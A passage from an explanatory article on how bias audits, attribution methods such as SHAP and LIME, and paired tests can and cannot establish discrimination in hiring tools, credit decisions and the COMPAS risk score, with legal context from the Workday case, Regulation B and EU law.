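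That comparison overstates what the ranking adds to the swap. To rank the decisions, the auditor has to run the model on both versions of every application, and those runs already show whose decision changed. Reviewers could therefore find everyone affected by looking at 0.9% of the decisions. The paper also reports that its ranking identifies changed decisions with near-perfect accuracy, but because it defines a changed decision by the same swap, this isn't independent evidence that the method detects bias.

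The attribution step did worse. One rejected applicant scored 28.1, and changing the protected inputs raised her score to 66.3, a difference of about 38 points. The attribution assigned −9.8 points to being female, −7.2 to being over 40 and −4.5 to belonging to a racial minority. These total −21.5, which leaves more than 16 of the 38 points unaccounted for. The attributions came from a simplified linear version of the model, and the real model wasn't linear. An applicant who used these figures to challenge her rejection would understate the harm by over 40%.

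When the list of protected inputs is short, the auditor can easily compute exact Shapley values, which add up to the full difference. For example, three inputs that are each either changed or unchanged give only eight combinations, so the auditor can run the model on all of them.

Running the audit more times won't reveal a proxy that isn't on its list. When the researcher reversed every flagged decision, the impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45 for sex and from 0.39 to 0.58 for race, still well below 0.80 in both cases. The rest of the disparity came through inputs that the audit had classed as legitimate, such as education and weekly hours. The swap didn't change these inputs, so it couldn't show whether the model gave them more weight than the job justified.

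### What New York City's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios but does not have to run a paired test or explain any decision. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 a day per violation. The state comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025.

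Under this law, a tool that treated names as GPT-3.5-turbo did could have a published ratio of 0.98, which would give no one a reason to investigate. Differences in who applied for which jobs could give a tool that never used race a ratio of 0.71, which would be a reason to look further.

### What the Workday case would have to prove

In a major US lawsuit over AI hiring tools, the plaintiff needs evidence of what caused a disparity as well as evidence that it exists. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. He argues that Workday's recommendation tools discriminate. Workday denies this and says its technology uses only job qualifications.

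In May 2025, the court allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists what plaintiffs must show for disparate impact:

1. a significant disparate impact on a protected group
2. the specific practice or selection criteria at issue
3. a causal relationship between the two

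A comparison of selection rates addresses the first requirement. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* quotes Judge Rita Lin as saying that the plaintiffs can use statistics to prove the net effect of a single policy, even if some employers show no discriminatory effect.

An executive order in April 2025 told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory, but that hasn't stopped Mobley's private lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday make an early appeal of a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported.

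The evidence may be a bigger obstacle. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of those who joined. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and the court has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

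Nobody can compute an impact ratio for applicants over 40 without knowing applicants' ages, but a paired test doesn't need them, because the auditor chooses the age each test résumé implies. With access to the tools, an expert could submit each résumé twice, with graduation dates of 1990 and 2015, and count how often the rating changed. That would be evidence that the date affected the ratings of the résumés tested, but the plaintiffs would still need real applicants' data to show how many older people were affected.

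Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing these two groups is a sensible way to look for the features' effect, but most job applications end in rejection or silence, so the plaintiffs' outcomes could look the same even if the features lowered older applicants' chances. A better test would compare interview rates by age at the same employers before and after they turned a feature on.

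The disability claim depends on a proxy. In June 2026, the judge declined to dismiss an allegation that Workday's software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment, as Sellers reported. An expert could test this by comparing ratings for résumés that are identical except for an 18-month gap. Lower ratings for the résumés with the gap would show that the software penalises gaps, but not that gaps work as a proxy for disability, since parents and laid-off workers have them too. To show that gaps are a proxy, the plaintiffs would need data on how much more common they are among disabled applicants. Workday's statement that it looks only at qualifications wouldn't settle the matter either, because an unbroken work history could count as a qualification.

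## What can each kind of evidence establish in lending and criminal justice?

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, which is a large part of why they use attribution methods. New York City's hiring law doesn't require employers to explain rejections. In criminal justice, courts have relied on risk scores from a commercial tool with a secret formula, so outsiders have had to infer from the scores what the formula does.

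### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and federal rules discourage listing more than four. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how lenders prepare these notices. They first find the inputs that did most to raise the applicant's predicted risk of default, then translate them into standard phrases, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In a scorecard that adds up points for a dozen inputs, the first step is simple arithmetic. A machine-learning model may have hundreds of inputs that interact, so lenders use SHAP, LIME and similar tools for this step.

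The rules allow more than one baseline. A lender may compare the applicant with the average for all applicants or with people who scored just enough to pass. Here is a made-up example:

| | Points for payment history | Points for existing debts |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 20 | 25 |
| Average for all applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Average for applicants who just passed | 28 | 38 |

A notice to a rejected applicant could accurately name either payment history or debts as the main reason, depending on whom she is compared with. Compared with all applicants, she falls 20 points short on payment history and 15 on debts, so payment history is the main reason. Compared with applicants who just passed, she falls 8 points short on payment history and 13 on debts, so debts are the main reason.

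An accurate reason for one refusal may not explain a disparity between groups. Suppose every applicant starts with 100 points and needs 65 to be approved. The model subtracts 30 points for a missed payment and 10 for a short credit history. In both groups, 20% of people have missed a payment. A short history is unrelated to missed payments, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have one. The model refuses only applicants with both problems, who make up 16% of group 1 and 4% of group 0.

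Every refused applicant gets the same notice, with the missed payment first and the short history second. Missed payments are equally common in both groups, so they can't explain why group 1's refusal rate is four times as high, but an auditor who read all the notices might still conclude that they were the main problem. To find the cause, the auditor has to multiply each problem's points by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. Short histories account for 10 × (80% − 20%) = 6 points of the average gap in scores, and missed payments for 30 × (20% − 20%) = 0.

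### Do the tools find the same reasons?

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test commercial explanation tools on both tasks. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation. Seven technology companies took part, and the researchers published the results without saying which company produced each one.

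The researchers trained four credit models on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. A logistic regression and a small neural network used relatively few inputs. The two complex models, a large neural network and a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, used hundreds. The companies and the researchers then used their tools on the same models to pick four inputs to explain each of 3,000 credit card rejections. An applicant counted as rejected if their predicted risk of default was above 10%.

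Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect checks. They looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four inputs and counted how many the model would approve. If the four inputs really explained the refusal, few of these look-alikes should pass. They also changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and checked whether the model would now approve her. These are the averages for the complex models:

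| Source of the four reasons | Look-alikes approved | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest scores that raised the risk | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Random inputs | 33% | 2% |

SHAP did far better than LIME, but only when the tool kept the signs of the scores. Tools that ranked SHAP scores by absolute size did worse on complex models. Such a ranking can list a factor that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her.

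The look-alike check can't distinguish an input the model used from one that is only correlated with it. People with the same number of missed mortgage payments, for example, are likely to have similar credit histories in other ways too. The second check is better at this. When the researchers instead changed the inputs most closely correlated with the chosen four, the predicted risk fell by less than when they changed the chosen four themselves. This was true for every signed SHAP tool, but for only 56% of the LIME results.

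The tools often disagreed. The table shows the average number of the four reasons that two tools shared. The last column counts two inputs as the same if they contain the same kind of information, such as loan balances or severe delinquency.

| Tools compared | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, similar inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Signed SHAP only | 2.38 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
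| LIME only | 1.14 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

With a complex model, two tools explaining the same refusal typically agreed on fewer than one reason in four. Some of this disagreement is harmless. If one tool picks payments that were 30 days late and another picks payments that were 60 days late, the applicant might receive the same notice. But even after the researchers grouped the inputs, most pairs of tools disagreed on more than half the reasons. The researchers couldn't test the final wording of the notices because their data supplier had hidden the descriptions of many inputs.

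Even a good reason may not help an applicant decide what to do next. The companies also looked for changes that would get each person approved within a year. For XGBoost, the most successful tool found such changes for 98% of them, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person. A complex model gives each input a small weight, so a list of four inputs leaves out most of what produced the score.

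### From explaining a disparity to reducing it

For the second task, the companies named up to ten inputs that contributed most to the gap between minority and other applicants. The credit records didn't include race, so the researchers estimated who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

Some tools combined an attribution with a measure of how strongly each input was linked to minority status, while others used no attribution. The researchers tested each tool by reweighting the data so that its top input had the same distribution among minority and other applicants, then measuring the change in the impact ratio between the two groups. The tools that used SHAP did better than random inputs 98% of the time, compared with 19% for those that used no attribution. The toy lender shows why both the attribution and the link to minority status matter, since missed payments had the larger effect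 on scores but short histories caused the gap.

Equalising the top three inputs raised XGBoost's impact ratio by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.10 for three random inputs. People with the same number of bankruptcies, for instance, also tend to be alike in other ways, so the reweighting changes much more than the input it targets. The result shows that the listed inputs are associated with the disparity, but not that they cause it on their own.

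The researchers therefore also changed the ten inputs directly, without changing anything correlated with them. XGBoost's average gap in predicted risk narrowed from 0.57 to 0.51 standard deviations. But its impact ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.51, meaning the disparity in approvals grew, and only 4% of the results showed any improvement. Random changes lowered the ratio to 0.53, so much of the decline may have come from editing inputs in isolation.

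Removing the listed inputs and training a new model didn't work well either. For XGBoost, one of two approaches reduced the disparity but made the predictions much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without making the model fairer. A new model can often recover the lost information from the remaining inputs, as in the ROAR example with the college code.

Three automated methods did better by searching for models that were both accurate and fair, and none needed a list of the inputs behind the disparity. With a more generous cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others, an impact ratio of 0.72. The fairest alternatives raised minority approvals by 10 to 20 percentage points, with impact ratios of about 0.83 to 0.88, but they also approved more people who later defaulted.

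These were experimental models that had not gone through the months of revision a lender would do, and the researchers expected them to show larger disparities than models in use. Still, the trial is the best evidence available on commercial tools. A lender who knows which inputs drive a disparity may not know how to reduce it.

In a more recent trial, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed eight versions of SHAP to 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, over 3,735 case reviews. No version made the analysts' decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident. Explanations could likewise make a loan officer more confident in a biased refusal.

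### Correlated inputs and the Apple Card

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested how much ordinary correlations between inputs distort the results. (Their views are not necessarily the Bank's.) They created two artificial datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs each, one with independent inputs and one with correlated inputs. The typical correlation in the second was only about 0.20, similar to that in many credit datasets. They fitted four kinds of model and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, repeating the experiment 500 times.

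With independent inputs, the rankings almost perfectly matched the weights that generated the data. With correlated inputs, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Inputs among the true top three sometimes ranked below tenth.

Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the process that generated the data, not with what each model had learned, so their results don't establish that the explanations were unfaithful to the models. If a random forest relied on the second of two correlated inputs when only the first had affected the outcome, a faithful ranking would put the second one higher, and their test would count that ranking as an error. The experiment is better evidence against using attributions to learn why people default than against using them to learn what a lender's model did.

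They cite the Apple Card as a case that attribution methods struggle to explain. In 2019, customers complained that women were getting lower credit limits than men with similar finances, although gender was not an input to the model. An attribution could therefore have pointed only to inputs correlated with gender.

New York's financial regulator instead analysed outcomes, using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In 2021 it reported finding no unlawful discrimination against women. Some of the complaints came from married couples who assumed that sharing their finances would give them the same limit, but the bank assessed each spouse's credit record separately. The reasons for individual decisions helped explain those complaints, but only the comparison across applicants could show whether women in general did worse than similar men.

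### Must the reasons be accurate?

In the US, at least on paper, the reasons a lender gives for a decision against an applicant must be the real ones. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main credit discrimination statute. The CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), the official commentary on the regulation, says that reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a reason even if its connection with creditworthiness isn't obvious, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

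That amounts to a faithfulness requirement, but it doesn't specify a test or an acceptable error rate. The CFPB (2022) came closer to doing so when it announced that lenders using complex algorithms must still provide "specific and accurate explanations". As Blattner and colleagues note, in the accompanying circular the CFPB told lenders to "validate the accuracy" of methods that only approximate a model. In another circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders can't pick reasons from a standard checklist when those reasons don't accurately describe the real ones.

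The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed its advice on complex models but left the regulation in place. The 2026 changes to Regulation B cover disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but they don't remove the duty to give reasons.

The changes do affect what a group disparity can prove. They took effect on July 21, 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the statute (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued on October 29 to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360,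 *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

States can also set their own rules on disparate impact. New Jersey has adopted one, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender's approval rates can therefore still lead to a state case even if federal regulators no longer act on them.

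Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision's main elements and of the role that certain high-risk systems played in it. This right covers credit scoring. The article doesn't explicitly require the explanation to match the model's computation, but a false explanation would hardly be meaningful.

EU data protection law is more specific. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Explaining how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would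 not.

An auditor can provide that kind of explanation by changing the data and rerunning the model. An attribution may not provide it, since a score of −10 for income doesn't show what income would have been high enough. The court also ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much to disclose. This at least gives someone outside the company a chance to check the explanation. But neither the ruling nor the AI Act specifies how to measure faithfulness.

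### COMPAS and the two measures of error

In criminal justice, the best-known dispute over a biased model concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), kept the full formula secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were charged with a new crime within two years. Its results for the general risk score were as follows, where "higher risk" means a medium or high score:

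| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new charge, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new charge, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New charge, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| New charge, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they later faced a new charge. Among those who did not, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had labelled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk. So COMPAS was more likely to overestimate the risk of Black defendants and underestimate that of white defendants.

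Northpointe compared defendants who had received the same label. Among those labelled higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new charge. The label was therefore about equally accurate for both groups. Northpointe argued that this was the right standard because a judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be charged again.

Both sets of figures are correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why they can conflict:

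FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group with a new charge, and FPR is the false positive rate, which ProPublica reported as 45% for one group and 23% for the other. PPV is the share of people labelled higher risk who had a new charge, and FNR is the share of people with a new charge whom the tool labelled lower risk. If p differs between two groups but PPV and FNR are the same, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool produces no false positives.

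In the Broward data, the recidivism rate (p) was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%. The gap in false positive rates between the two groups would still have been about 17 percentage points, compared with the actual 21. Most of the gap could therefore arise even if the formula treated otherwise identical people the same.

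The difference in p could come from discrimination. The data record charges rather than crimes, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcomes treated as correct are biased too. Even a completely faithful explanation of COMPAS can't show whether this is happening.

### Did COMPAS rely on race?

ProPublica also fitted a regression to the scores and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to be labelled higher risk, after adjusting for criminal history, later offending, age and sex. Many readers took this to mean that the formula itself penalised Black people.

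Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) challenged that conclusion in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. A regression fitted to a secret model's scores only approximates the model, much like the simple models that LIME fits. Race can have a weight in the approximation even if it has none in the original.

A regression that groups ages into broad bands can attribute an effect of age to race. ProPublica's regression divided defendants into three age bands, the youngest being under 25. Suppose a tool uses only age, and gives 9 points to an 18-year-old and 6 to a 24-year-old. Suppose also that in the youngest band, 80% of Black defendants are 18 and the rest are 24, while white defendants are split evenly between those ages. Black defendants then average 8.4 points and white defendants 7.5. A regression that treats everyone in the band as the same age will attribute the 0.9-point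 difference to race, although any two people of exactly the same age get the same score.

Rudin and colleagues estimated how COMPAS scores varied with age, subtracted that effect, and found that the remainder did not necessarily depend on race, except through criminal history. They also showed that a model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure of error rates. Their analysis is an approximation too, since they couldn't see the formula or all of its inputs. It shows that the scores are compatible with a formula that doesn't use race directly, but not that COMPAS uses one.

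| Claim about COMPAS | Evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants without a new charge were labelled higher risk more often | Outcomes | A disparity in errors |
| A higher-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups | Outcomes | Similar accuracy for one label |
| Black defendants with similar records got higher scores | Regression on the scores | An unexplained difference, which may come from omitted or badly measured inputs |
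| The scores need not depend on race beyond age and criminal history | Partial reconstruction | One possible account of the formula |

Northpointe says that race is not an input. If so, changing only a defendant's race in a paired test would not change the score, as with the Apple Card and gender. An auditor with access to the tool could test possible proxies instead. For example, the COMPAS questionnaire asks whether a parent has ever been in prison. The auditor could change that answer and recalculate the score to see whether the answer affects it, without reconstructing the formula from other people's scores.

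Defendants generally haven't had that access. Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin after a court considered his COMPAS score, argued that he couldn't challenge a method he wasn't allowed to inspect. The state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It let judges keep using the scores, but not as the deciding factor in a sentence, and required written warnings about their limitations.

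### Would simpler models make attributions unnecessary?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. Any other explanation will be wrong about some people. If it agrees with the model on 90% of defendants, it is wrong about one in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether she is among them. Even when an explanation makes the same prediction as the model, it may use different inputs.

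This argument applies most directly to methods that replace a model with a simpler imitation. A gradient or an occlusion score measures something narrower than the whole model's behavior, such as how the model's score changes when one input is removed. That measurement can be exactly right, but an auditor still has to know what it measures.

Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to read. One example for the Broward data predicts a new arrest if any of these applies:

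- The defendant is male and 18 to 20 years old.
- The defendant is 21 to 23 years old and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

Rudin reported that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018) similarly found that a model using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The first rule also explicitly uses sex, so an auditor can see this without a heat-map or a randomization test, and a court can go straight to discussing whether that use is acceptable.

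One objection to simple models is that they lose accuracy on harder tasks. In Blattner and colleagues' trial, the complex credit models were more accurate than most of the simple ones and had smaller disparities. A lender who switched to a simple model could therefore refuse more creditworthy minority applicants. But the simple models in that trial also used far fewer inputs, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from complexity. A readable model with better-chosen inputs might perform as well.

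A readable model can also discriminate through a proxy that its readers don't recognise. The simple model in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment did this by using women's colleges as a proxy for gender.

Secrecy is a separate problem from complexity. Northpointe's guide describes its score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum, which is one of the easiest kinds of model to explain. If outsiders had the weights and the inputs, they could calculate each input's contribution to the score exactly. Rudin and colleagues blame much of the COMPAS dispute on the lack of transparency. If a court required a simple model but let the vendor keep it secret, defendants, like Loomis, would be unable to check how their scores were calculated.

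Free text is harder to fit into three rules. A lender or employer could limit a language model to extracting facts from documents, such as years of experience, and pass them to a published scorecard that makes the decision. Auditing the scorecard would then require no attributions. But the language model might still extract different facts from the same document when the name at the top changes, so an auditor would need to run paired tests on the extraction step.
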